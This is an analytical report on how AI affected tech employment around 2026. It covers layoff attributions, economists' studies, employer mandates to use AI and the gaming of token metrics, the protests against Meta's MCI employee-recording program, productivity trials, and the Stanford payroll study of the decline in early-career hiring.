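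The timing of higher interest rates fits the 2023 peak in layoffs but not the 2026 increase, because the Federal Reserve had been reducing rates since September 2024. Rates still matter to a company such as Oracle, which borrows for data centres, but the interest it pays is part of the cost of AI and so isn't really a rival explanation.

#### Tax rules

A change in US tax law made programmers more expensive to employ from 2022. Before then, a company could deduct all its software development costs from its taxable income in the year it spent the money. Afterwards, it had to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen years for work done abroad.

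A start-up that earned $1 million in a year and spent all of it on American programmers would have made no profit. But under the 2022 rules it could deduct only $100,000 of those wages in the first year, because the law treated the spending as starting halfway through the year. It would have had $900,000 of taxable income and owed $189,000 at the 21 per cent corporate rate, with no cash left to pay it. A small company in that position might well lay off a programmer.

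Large, profitable companies could absorb the change more easily. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for American work but left the rules for work abroad as they were. The tax law may therefore have contributed to earlier layoffs, but in 2026 it gave companies a reason to keep programmers in the United States. None of the three rival causes explains very well why tech layoffs rose again in 2026, when cuts in most other industries were falling.

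### The reply from those who see real displacement

Timing is the best argument that AI explains more of the layoffs. Coding agents improved greatly from late 2025, and announced tech layoffs rose in the year that followed. Levanon's figures on the information sector's output and hours also fit a larger role for AI, at least for the most recent years.

The layoff figures can also understate displacement. Salesforce removed many of its support jobs by not replacing people who left, and no tracker counts a vacancy a company never advertised. Freelancers and contractors can also lose work without an announcement.

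Employers sometimes have reasons to avoid mentioning AI, too. Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had written in June 2025 that AI would reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years, but he said the October cuts were about the company's culture and not really driven by AI at that point. He may have been right, but a company that expects to make more cuts and wants its remaining staff to adopt AI willingly has good reason not to link layoffs to AI.

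Andy Challenger, the chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, thinks the November figures mark a change. Human Resources Director quoted him as saying that insurers and consumer goods makers were "tying AI and automation to long-term plans for how the work gets done". Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the most on record for their industry, and Allstate was among those that cited AI. Insurers have less need than software companies to impress investors with an AI strategy, so their explanation may deserve a little more trust. Studies have also found relatively more layoffs at large companies that adopt AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. This suggests a link, but large companies also hired the most during the pandemic.

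The evidence supports a fairly high estimate of AI's role in the 2026 tech layoffs if the cost of AI and expectations about it count as causes. TradingPlatforms' figure of 56 per cent is not absurd on that definition. AI had probably taken over the work of a much smaller share of laid-off workers by the time they left, and few such cases are well documented outside customer support and some programming.

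### What economists have found

The main studies of overall employment have found little effect from AI so far. The most widely cited is *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues, 2025), from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre. It used the US government's monthly household survey to see whether people were moving between occupations unusually fast after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

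They compared each occupation's share of workers at the start of the period with its share later, added up the changes, counting rises and falls alike, and halved the total. If programmers fell from 5 per cent of workers to 3 per cent, nurses rose from 5 per cent to 7 per cent and nothing else changed, the result would be 2 per cent, the proportion of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix.

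The mix of occupations changed only about one percentage point more than it had over a similar period in the early years of the internet, and the faster change had started before ChatGPT appeared. If AI were putting people out of work, a growing share of the unemployed should have come from jobs with high AI exposure, but the researchers found no clear upward trend. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* that the lab was still finding no sign of widespread disruption early in 2026.

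In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in eleven occupations with high AI exposure, including software development and customer support, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after the tools arrived. Chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their working time on average but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent.

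The study surveyed Danish workers, who have different legal protections from Americans, in 2023 and 2024. Most people then used chatbots to help with their own work, not agents that could finish a day's programming alone. The study provides strong evidence about the tools of that time but very little about those of late 2026.

Anthropic, which has less reason than most to play down what AI can do, reached a similar result. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026) combined records of how people use the company's Claude models with US employment data, and found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their method could have detected a doubling of those workers' unemployment rate from 3 to 6 per cent, but might have missed a smaller increase.

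AI did not appear to have caused mass unemployment in the US by late 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but the unemployment rate fell to 4 per cent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argued that national jobs data did not support employers' claims about AI.

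The AI-attributed layoffs are too few to show up in national statistics. The US labour force has about 170 million people. Even if AI had caused all 142,393 of the job cuts that employers blamed on it in 2026, and none of those workers had found another job, the unemployment rate would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. National data can rule out mass unemployment, but they can't show whether AI caused a particular engineer in San Francisco to be laid off. Studies of narrower groups are more likely to find an effect, and the most striking results so far concern workers under 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

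## Pressure to use AI tools and the Meta monitoring dispute

Tech workers who kept their jobs in 2026 complained about their employers telling them to use AI, checking that they did, and expecting more work as a result. Meta went further and recorded how its US staff used their computers so that it could train AI agents on the recordings.

### How an AI mandate works

Mandates to use AI usually begin with an instruction from senior management. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that he expected everyone to use AI, and that any team wanting to hire must first show why AI couldn't do the work. By February 2026 Microsoft had told its employees that using AI was "no longer optional", according to Flowtivity's *Your Boss Will Soon Measure You in Tokens* (2026).

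Managers then check who is complying, which is easy because AI tools log every request. Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, according to Savvymonk's *Amazon, Meta, and Microsoft Workers Are Gaming AI Usage Metrics*. Many companies count tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported that Microsoft has internal dashboards for this and a leaderboard, and that some of its most senior engineers, a group that used to write little code, have ranked in the top five.

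By February, Meta was grading people on "AI-driven impact" in performance reviews, and its engineers later learned that their token use would count too, according to The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*. Amazon told staff that it would not use their token counts in reviews. Several employees still believed their managers were watching the figures, and one spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools, Fortune (2026) reported in May.

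Finally, managers expect faster work. If a team using AI finishes a two-week project in one week, its manager may well allow only one week for the next project, including the parts that AI does badly.

Dan Freedman, a software engineer at Google for 14 years and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Tech Policy Press that he was under pressure from two sides, because Google wanted more work from him and wanted him to "use this thing that doesn't work to do that work". He said Google's engineers used to take pride in careful, deliberate work, but leadership's guidance had become "ship it now".

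Google said in April that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, which suggests that the tools work at least some of the time. But the figure doesn't measure the time engineers spend explaining tasks to the tools and checking and fixing the results, so AI could write most of the company's code and still be a nuisance on the problems a particular engineer has to solve.

*How AI replaced me* (Uchino-Beach, 2026), by a former customer success manager at an educational technology company, describes how the company gradually required staff to use more AI from late 2025. At first, staff had to run documents through Anthropic's Claude and let an AI tool take notes in meetings. Later they had to schedule AI tasks, generate presentations and build their own AI dashboards. In April the chief executive introduced an app he had made with AI, in which everyone reported their week's results and problems.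 The company eventually laid off 40 people, about a fifth of its staff, and told the rest that AI would replace those roles. Uchino-Beach doubts that it can, because the job depended on knowing why a school had stopped using the product, which usage data alone didn't explain.

### How employees gamed the rankings

Some employees responded by using as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. This is easy with an agent, which rereads the conversation and the files it has opened at every step. An agent holding 50,000 tokens of text uses about 2 million tokens over 40 steps, whether or not the result is good.

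Munis (2026) reported in April that one Meta employee had independently built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which listed the company's 250 heaviest AI users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of over 700 million per employee. Neither Mark Zuckerberg nor the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, made the list. The leaderboard came down after the press reported on it.

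Amazon's rankings had a similar effect. Staff set AI agents to do useless tasks, and Amazon scrapped the rankings. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told employees, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in about four months and later capped spending on tokens.

Fear was a motive as well as ambition. A Microsoft engineer admitted to The Pragmatic Engineer that they had inflated their token use to avoid appearing near the bottom. This was a sensible precaution in a year of large layoffs, and it meant that the figures partly reflected how worried people were about their jobs.

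### What Meta recorded

On 21 April 2026 Meta told employees about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), a program it was installing on the work computers of its US staff. MCI captured their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasionally took screenshots, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). RTÉ reported that it ran on work-related apps and hundreds of websites, including Google, LinkedIn, GitHub and Slack.

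Meta wanted the recordings to train agents that operate a computer as a person does. Such an agent takes a screenshot, chooses an action such as clicking a button at a certain position, then repeats the process with the new screen. It can learn from examples that pair a screen with what a skilled person did next. The internet has plenty of text for training chatbots but very few records of people doing computer tasks such as filling in expense forms. Meta's memo said its models still had trouble with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

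Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's superintelligence team, said in 2024 that a lack of data was the biggest obstacle to building many abilities into AI models. Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, said there was "no pool of really valuable agent data" readily available. Tens of thousands of office workers could supply a lot of that data.

When an employee asked about opting out of MCI, Bosworth replied that there was no opt-out on a work laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Others worried that MCI could observe them in Gmail, and he suggested not checking personal email on their work computers. Meta did not record staff in Europe because EU privacy law does not permit this kind of surveillance, as Carolan (2026) explained in *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*.

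### Why workers said they were training their replacements

*Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices* (Paul, 2026) reported that many employees saw MCI as helping to design the bots that would replace them. They had good reason to think so. The day before the announcement, Bosworth had described to staff a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and people direct and review them. He wanted the agents to notice when a person had to step in, and to do better the next time. Two days after the announcement, Meta confirmed that the May layoffs would go ahead.

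Meta defended the monitoring by saying that its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, talked of agents that would help people complete everyday tasks. He said Meta would use the recordings only to train models, never to assess employees' performance, and that it had safeguards for sensitive content.

Stone's account and the workers' can both be true, because if an agent completes someone's everyday tasks, the company may need fewer people to do them. In a later issue of The Pulse, Gergely Orosz reported that Meta had wanted to shrink teams by 60 per cent because of AI. But MCI can't have produced replacements for the people who lost their jobs in May, because Meta had been recording for only four weeks. Meta has not explained how it used the data, or whether it trained any model on it. The workers were right about Meta's aim, but nobody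 has shown that anyone lost a job because of the recordings.

### The flyers and the petition

On 12 May, employees in at least five US offices asked colleagues to sign a petition against MCI. They left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on toilet paper dispensers. The flyers read, "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" Both the flyers and the petition cited workers' legal right to organise. Meta employees in Britain had also begun a union drive.

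*Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, a copy of the text posted online, contains one demand, that Meta not collect data on how employees, contractors and interns use their computers in order to train AI. The signers said that MCI would inevitably pick up Social Security numbers and health information, and that Meta had a poor record of protecting such data. In 2024 the Irish regulator fined Meta €91 million for storing users' passwords in plain text. The signers also complained that only executives could opt out.

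The two sides disagreed about whether Meta had checked the privacy risks. The petitioners said that staff who asked about privacy reviews had not received a completed one. Bosworth told employees that the project had passed a review of "the usual kind".

More than 1,000 people had signed by 20 May and more than 1,600 by mid-June, about 2 per cent of Meta's workforce. A similar share signed at Google, but it took eighteen months to reach that level there, compared with weeks at Meta. Nearly 20,000 employees saw an engineer's internal post against the program, according to Futurism. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026) reported that more than 2,000 liked a post by Mack Ward, a software engineer, who called AI "a freight train" but said there was still time to brake.

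### The forced transfers

In the same weeks, Meta was requiring staff to move into AI teams. On 18 May it told 7,000 workers it was reassigning them to groups working on AI products, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). Janelle Gale, the head of personnel, said smaller teams and a flatter structure would make people more productive and their work more rewarding.

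The most unpopular reassignment was to Applied AI, a unit Meta created in March that had about 6,500 people by June. The State of AI reported that most learned of their transfer from a surprise email and could either join the unit or leave Meta. They called the transfers "the draft". Engineers who used to choose their own teams now wrote coding puzzles that Meta's models couldn't yet solve, or labelled data for the models. One engineer told WIRED, "It's literally the gulag". Orosz estimated that one in every five or six Meta engineers may have been labelling data full time.

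The company promised that people who joined would be safe from the May layoffs, but the draft was still unwelcome. In an internal chat, one worker asked, "Getting drafted, can I switch with someone getting laid off instead?"

The transfers made the fear of replacement more concrete, because four employees told The New York Times that Applied AI would build tools from the MCI recordings. A drafted engineer might therefore both supply the data and help turn it into an agent.

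In June, Bosworth told staff that the reorganisation had been "atrocious" and that morale was near the worst he had seen in 20 years. Zuckerberg admitted mistakes and promised no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. Around 25 June, Meta told the drafted staff that they could choose whether to stay in the unit.

### The 30-minute pause and the data leak

Meta made its first concession on MCI on 2 June. Employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, and some could apply for an exemption, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). Those eligible included employees who handled sensitive material and those whose home internet connection couldn't support the uploads. According to heise's *After protests*, Meta also said it would summarise what people typed instead of storing the exact words, and that only a few engineers could see the raw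 data.

A pause button lets employees stop the monitoring before they open their bank accounts, but they can't anticipate when a colleague will message them about a health problem. It also doesn't address the objection to training a replacement. The petitioners continued to demand that Meta scrap the program "entirely, immediately, forever".

On 22 June a Meta engineer warned colleagues that anyone inside the company could open databases of MCI recordings. Meta suspended the program that day. It said it had no sign that any employee had improperly viewed the data, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. The petitioners had predicted this kind of failure, and Meta had given its assurance about strict access less than three weeks before the warning.

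The leak was the immediate cause of the suspension, but the petition probably mattered too, since thousands of employees already knew about MCI and angry comments filled the internal forums within hours.

Meta has suspended MCI and indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In mid-September the program was still off and the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. The workers had stopped the recording for the time being, but they had no binding promise that Meta would not resume it.

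Twenty-six Meta employees allege in a lawsuit that the company used data from their keystrokes, screens, messages and email to score their productivity, then used the scores to decide whom to lay off, according to Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026). A federal judge declined to halt the layoffs but said the case raised "serious questions". If Meta used MCI data this way, it broke its promise not to use the recordings to assess performance. The dates make that doubtful, because within days of launching MCI, Meta had decided how many people to lay off. But it could have chosen the names later or used other records of employees' work.

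### Whether AI has made the work more stressful

TechEquity, a research and advocacy non-profit in Oakland, surveyed 373 self-described tech workers across the United States, some of them unemployed. KQED's *AI Is Making Tech Workers ‘Anxious and Overworked,’ New Report Says* reported in December 2026 that 78 per cent of respondents said AI had increased stress at work. Among those with jobs, 64 per cent said AI had significantly changed their workplace, and 76 per cent worried about how it would affect their job security.

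TechEquity wrote the report with What We Will, a group that organises tech workers affected by AI. People unhappy about AI are more likely to hear of such a survey and complete it, so 78 per cent is probably too high for the industry as a whole.

Lenny's Newsletter ran a much larger survey, of about 6,000 tech professionals, and got similar results. The share reporting significant burnout rose from 44.7 to 55.7 per cent, and the share optimistic about their careers fell from 54.8 to 48.7 per cent. Only 22 per cent worried about losing their job to AI. The most common fear was doing more work for the same pay, which is close to Freedman's complaint. These respondents were also volunteers, but the newsletter is popular with product managers and has no stake in organising them.

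Neither survey can separate the effect of AI from that of the layoffs, because layoffs leave the remaining staff with more work regardless of the tools they use.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months in 2025 studying a US technology company with about 200 employees, which offered AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. People worked faster, took on tasks that had belonged to others, and let work spread into their lunch breaks and evenings. So AI can increase workloads even when its use is optional. An employer that requires it and then bases targets on the faster pace is likely to make this worse.

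### Whether AI makes programmers faster

In the Lenny's Newsletter survey, 82 per cent said AI made them measurably more productive. People are poor judges of this, according to a 2025 trial by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI can do. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who each worked on a large open-source project they knew well. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each. With AI, the tasks took 19 per cent longer. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

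Opponents of mandates often quote this result, but it concerns the tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment that August and published the results in February 2026. Programmers returning from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 per cent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 slowdown is no longer good evidence that the tools don't work.

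Experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company found gains even with older tools. The companies gave a coding assistant to randomly chosen developers, out of nearly 4,900 in the study. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that developers with the assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks, and that less experienced developers gained the most. But the study counted each set of code changes submitted for review as a task, and a developer can submit more of those without building anything more useful.

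The evidence on code quality is mixed. Markus Borg and colleagues asked 151 people, nearly all of them professional developers, to work on a web application. One group added a feature, some of them using AI, and a second group then extended that code without AI. Code written with AI was no harder to extend. Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. The projects sped up only temporarily, but their code became more complex and set off more automated warnings for as long as the researchers followed them. Borg's short exercise was unlikely to detect problems that build up over months, which are the ones Freedman has in mind when he talks about careful work.

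An Anthropic experiment published in January 2026 gives some support to the TechEquity respondent who wondered whether they could still code by hand. In the experiment, 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use AI scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, against 67 per cent for those who couldn't, and were not significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did much better than those who just handed it the task.

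### The employers' case

Employers argue that people need practice before they benefit from AI tools, and that many won't practise unless someone makes them. Meta urged its staff to use agents even if this slowed them down at first. The evidence tends to support this argument. In Borg's experiment, people who already used AI regularly sped up considerably more than others, although AI may have suited them best to begin with. The tools have also changed so quickly that an engineer who tried one in 2024 and gave up would have a badly outdated opinion.

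A company also has a legitimate interest in how its staff work. If its competitors build software twice as fast, it may go out of business, and its staff would lose their jobs. This is a good reason to pay for AI tools and give people time to learn them.

The gains found in studies of AI tools are a weak reason to count employees' tokens. Amazon's experience suggests that rankings mainly encourage people to use more tokens, and SHRM, the professional body for personnel managers, has treated tokenmaxxing as an example of a poorly designed performance measure. The studies also don't justify raising everyone's targets at once, because the gains vary so much between people and tasks. METR has had trouble finding tasks that programmers would do without AI, which suggests that many of them no longer need to be told to use it. A mandate puts the most pressure on those who still avoid it, who may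 include the engineers whose work it helps least.

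## Early-career programmers and the entry-level job market

Many computer science graduates of the mid-2020s applied for hundreds of jobs and rarely got a reply. Unlike the staff of Google and Meta, they had no employer to petition, and neither of the petitions at those companies asked for more entry-level jobs.

### What graduates told reporters

A few days before he graduated from Tulane University, Jack Zemke was thinking of moving back in with his parents. Employers had ignored most of his hundreds of applications, according to *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026), an Associated Press story. Then, at an engineering conference, he told an employee of a civil engineering firm about a group project, a search tool that used AI. The firm wanted someone to promote AI to its staff, and it hired him. A year later, at 23, he moved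 to an AI start-up.

Collins Kibet, a Kenyan graduate of Southern New Hampshire University, also sent out hundreds of applications. He got a handful of interviews, most of them with AI bots. He told the reporters that when he spoke to a person and mentioned he would need a work visa, "everybody just keeps quiet". He eventually started his own software company because he couldn't find a job. Immigration policy explains part of his difficulty, since the Trump administration wants to raise the fee for an H-1B visa to more than $100,000.

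Such long searches have become common. Students in the class of 2026 sent 23 applications for each full-time job, compared with 11 for the class of 2023, according to CWU Career Services' *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026). These figures cover all subjects and overstate how much harder it has become to find work, because online forms and AI tools make it easy to apply for more jobs. They help explain employers' silence, as an employer with twice as many applications can't read them all carefully. Among computer science students, 70 per cent were pessimistic about their careers, and nearly 30 per cent said they would have chosen a different subject knowing what they know now.

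New programmers used to spend their first 12 to 18 months on routine work while a mentor taught them how the company's live systems worked, according to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026). They wrote boilerplate (standard code that differs little between programs), tested small pieces of software and fixed simple bugs. Coding agents now do much of this work. Nicholas Mattei, who teaches computer science at Tulane, told the Associated Press that companies want graduates ready to "jump into a middle management role", which he called "kind of crazy".

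### Graduate hiring and unemployment

The venture capital firm SignalFire tracks careers using a database of more than 650 million people, which it also uses to help the companies it invests in recruit. By its count, entry-level hiring at twelve large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Amazon, has fallen by about 65 per cent since 2019, while their hiring of engineers at all levels has fallen by only 11 per cent. If both figures are roughly right, these companies still hire engineers but train far fewer new ones.

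SignalFire's figure for early-stage start-ups, a drop of 76 per cent, is harder to believe. A year earlier, its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) found that start-ups' graduate hiring had fallen by just over 30 per cent since 2019. For both figures to be correct, start-ups would have had to cut graduate hiring by about two-thirds in a year, while their total hiring stayed only 4 per cent below its 2019 level. The firm more likely changed its definition of an entry-level job or a start-up.

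SignalFire also found that recent graduates of the top computer science programmes were twice as likely as the class of 2022 to call themselves founders. SignalFire, which invests in start-ups and so has reason to welcome more founders, presents this as ambitious young people avoiding a frozen job market. Kibet, who is also a founder, would have preferred a job.

The unemployment rate for recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering is about 7.1 per cent, according to an Associated Press analysis. The rate for recent graduates in all subjects was 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

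Part of the problem is that the number of recent computing graduates tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024. Students were drawn to the field because they had seen earlier classes get job offers without applying. Even a growing industry might have struggled to hire that many graduates, and software vacancies on the job site Indeed had peaked in early 2022.

Hollingsworth and Forster point out that philosophy and art history graduates now have higher employment rates than computer scientists. But those rates include graduates in jobs that don't need a degree. In the New York Federal Reserve's figures for 2023, about 41 per cent of recent philosophy graduates with jobs were in that position, compared with about 17 per cent in computer science. Some unemployed programmers are probably holding out for a professional job. Others have given up on one. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut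 out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, describes graduates in subjects exposed to AI taking jobs in shops and restaurants, which lowers the unemployment rate but doesn't help their careers.

### The Stanford payroll study

Unemployment figures can't show whether AI is the cause. The best-known attempt to find out is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They first published their results in August 2025 and revised them a year later. Their data are anonymous records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million Americans. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers each month.

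The economists scored each occupation's exposure to AI using an earlier study, in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each task in a job. A task counts in full if the language model could save that much time alone, and half if it would need extra software. According to Anthropic, 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations are exposed by this measure. The score describes what AI could do in theory, so an occupation can have high exposure even if few employers have bought the tools.

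They then sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and compared employment in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The most exposed groups therefore had 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). In July 2025, the shortfall was 15 per cent.

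Older workers in exposed occupations did much better. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent, in line with other jobs. Software development follows the same pattern. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since late 2022, according to the blog post *A proposal* (2026), while companies have continued to hire more senior engineers.

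Most of the decline came from companies hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell after 2022, so layoff trackers miss nearly all of the decline. It was steepest in the western United States, which includes Silicon Valley. Across that region, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21 per cent.

### How the comparison works

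If a general slump removed a tenth of all jobs, groups of 100 programmers aged 22 to 25, 100 older programmers and 100 warehouse workers aged 22 to 25 would each shrink to 90, with no gap between them. If the other two groups shrank to 90 but the young programmers fell to 72, the slump would explain only the first 10 of their lost jobs. The other 18, which leave young programmers with 20 per cent fewer jobs than the other two groups, must have another cause.

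The cause has to be something that affects people who are both young and in exposed jobs. A collapse in demand for software would have hurt older programmers too, and a general reluctance to hire young people would have hurt young warehouse workers. AI fits well, since it can do many of a beginner's tasks but lacks an experienced engineer's judgement.

The comparison can still give the wrong result if young programmers tend to work for companies that are in trouble for reasons unrelated to AI. In a hypothetical case where AI has no effect, a software company loses investors and cuts every kind of job by a fifth, while a hospital grows by a tenth.

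| Employer | Young programmers | Young staff in less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | 100 → 80 | 100 → 80 |
| Hospital | 10 → 11 | 100 → 110 |
| Both together | 110 → 91 | 200 → 190 |

Across all employers, the number of young programmers fell by 17 per cent and the number of other workers by 5 per cent, which leaves the programmers about 13 per cent behind. Within each employer, the two groups changed by the same percentage, so the gap comes entirely from where they worked.

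The economists tried to remove this kind of error by comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same company in the same month. With that control, they reported a relative decline of 13 per cent in their first version and 16 per cent in November 2025. In the 2026 revision they improved how they match job titles to occupations, and the controlled estimates turned out to depend heavily on such choices. Those estimates still point to a decline, but their precision varies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now lead with the simple 19 per cent comparison, which is easier to understand but does not guard against the error in the table. They also found similar results after excluding technology companies, so trouble in that industry is unlikely to explain the gap.

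Neither version of the comparison rules out a general hiring freeze that happens to hurt graduates most. Suppose a company employs 25 programmers of each age from 22 to 25. If it hires nobody for a year, the oldest 25 turn 26 and leave the age group, which shrinks from 100 to 75 although nobody has lost a job. A warehouse under the same freeze also loses the workers who turn 26, but people it hired at 18 turn 22 and replace them. A freeze unrelated to AI would therefore look like an effect of AI. Some critics make this objection, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a review of the research.

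The Stanford economists reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. People enter those jobs at about the same age whether or not AI can do the work, so the freeze should affect both kinds of job alike. This is a good answer, though the sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is small and its figures fluctuate.

### Explanations other than AI

Junior hiring began to fall in 2022, when AI models could do very little of a programmer's job, which suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline. A SIEPR review cites two papers that found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to drop after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022, but before ChatGPT came out. Erika McEntarfer, who ran the US Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025, and her co-authors on the review think that other factors plausibly drove the early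 decline and that AI became a more likely cause from 2024, when the models were better and more companies used them.

The Stanford team tested the interest-rate explanation by adjusting for how strongly each occupation reacts to rate rises. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers barely changed, staying at about 18 percentage points. But their measure relies on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of high rates on software firms. The gap also continued to widen after rates had peaked and started to fall, which is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

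Young people in exposed jobs had also done unusually well during the pandemic. Their employment rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, but the end of the boom doesn't explain the other 17.

Remote work might have made companies less willing to hire beginners, who learn more slowly when they can't sit next to a colleague. Using online career profiles and job advertisements, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. The Stanford economists applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to payroll data and still found a link with AI. Both groups may have analysed their data correctly, and nobody has yet explained why their results differ.

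Education is the most serious difficulty. When the economists adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell from about 18 points to 9. After they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, and they could no longer rule out that it was zero.

How much this matters depends on why education makes a difference. Language models are particularly good at what people learn from textbooks, so jobs that need a degree may have suffered because AI can do them. In that case, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. But if the pandemic left graduates worse prepared, the adjustment is right and the larger figure is too high. The true figure may well be somewhere between the two.

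The best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies requests to its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task completely or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly hand over the task, with no similar fall where they mostly work with the model. This link was steadily weaker for older workers, a pattern that interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce.

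The combined evidence makes it likely that AI has reduced the hiring of young programmers, at least since 2024. It doesn't justify attributing the full 19 per cent to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues explicitly decline to do so.

### Why other studies find little effect

The Yale Budget Lab found no unusual disruption across the whole labour market, a separate question from how early-career workers are faring. It wrote that its analysis complemented the studies of those workers, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*.

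Both results can be true because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19 per cent shortfall among those workers comes to roughly 1 per cent of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19). If all the missing workers had gone into different occupations, Yale's measure of the occupational mix would have risen by only about one percentage point. If a company hired a 40-year-old programmer instead of a 23-year-old, the measure wouldn't change.

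SIEPR found that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. These figures also leave out graduates who have never had a job, because statisticians assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. The Danish study of chatbots surveyed people who already had jobs. Studies like these would probably miss a drop in hiring of beginners. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), another review, concludes that detailed payroll data can reveal early effects that broad surveys hide.

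The American Community Survey, a large government survey that does record age and occupation, challenges the ADP findings more directly. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's customers tend to be larger firms, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to small companies that its sample doesn't cover.

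The two sources give similar figures, however, for professional, information and financial services, the industries that employ most programmers. The gap there was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The sources differ mostly on education, health care and public administration. The national figure of 19 per cent may therefore be too high, but the decline in programmers' main industries looks real.

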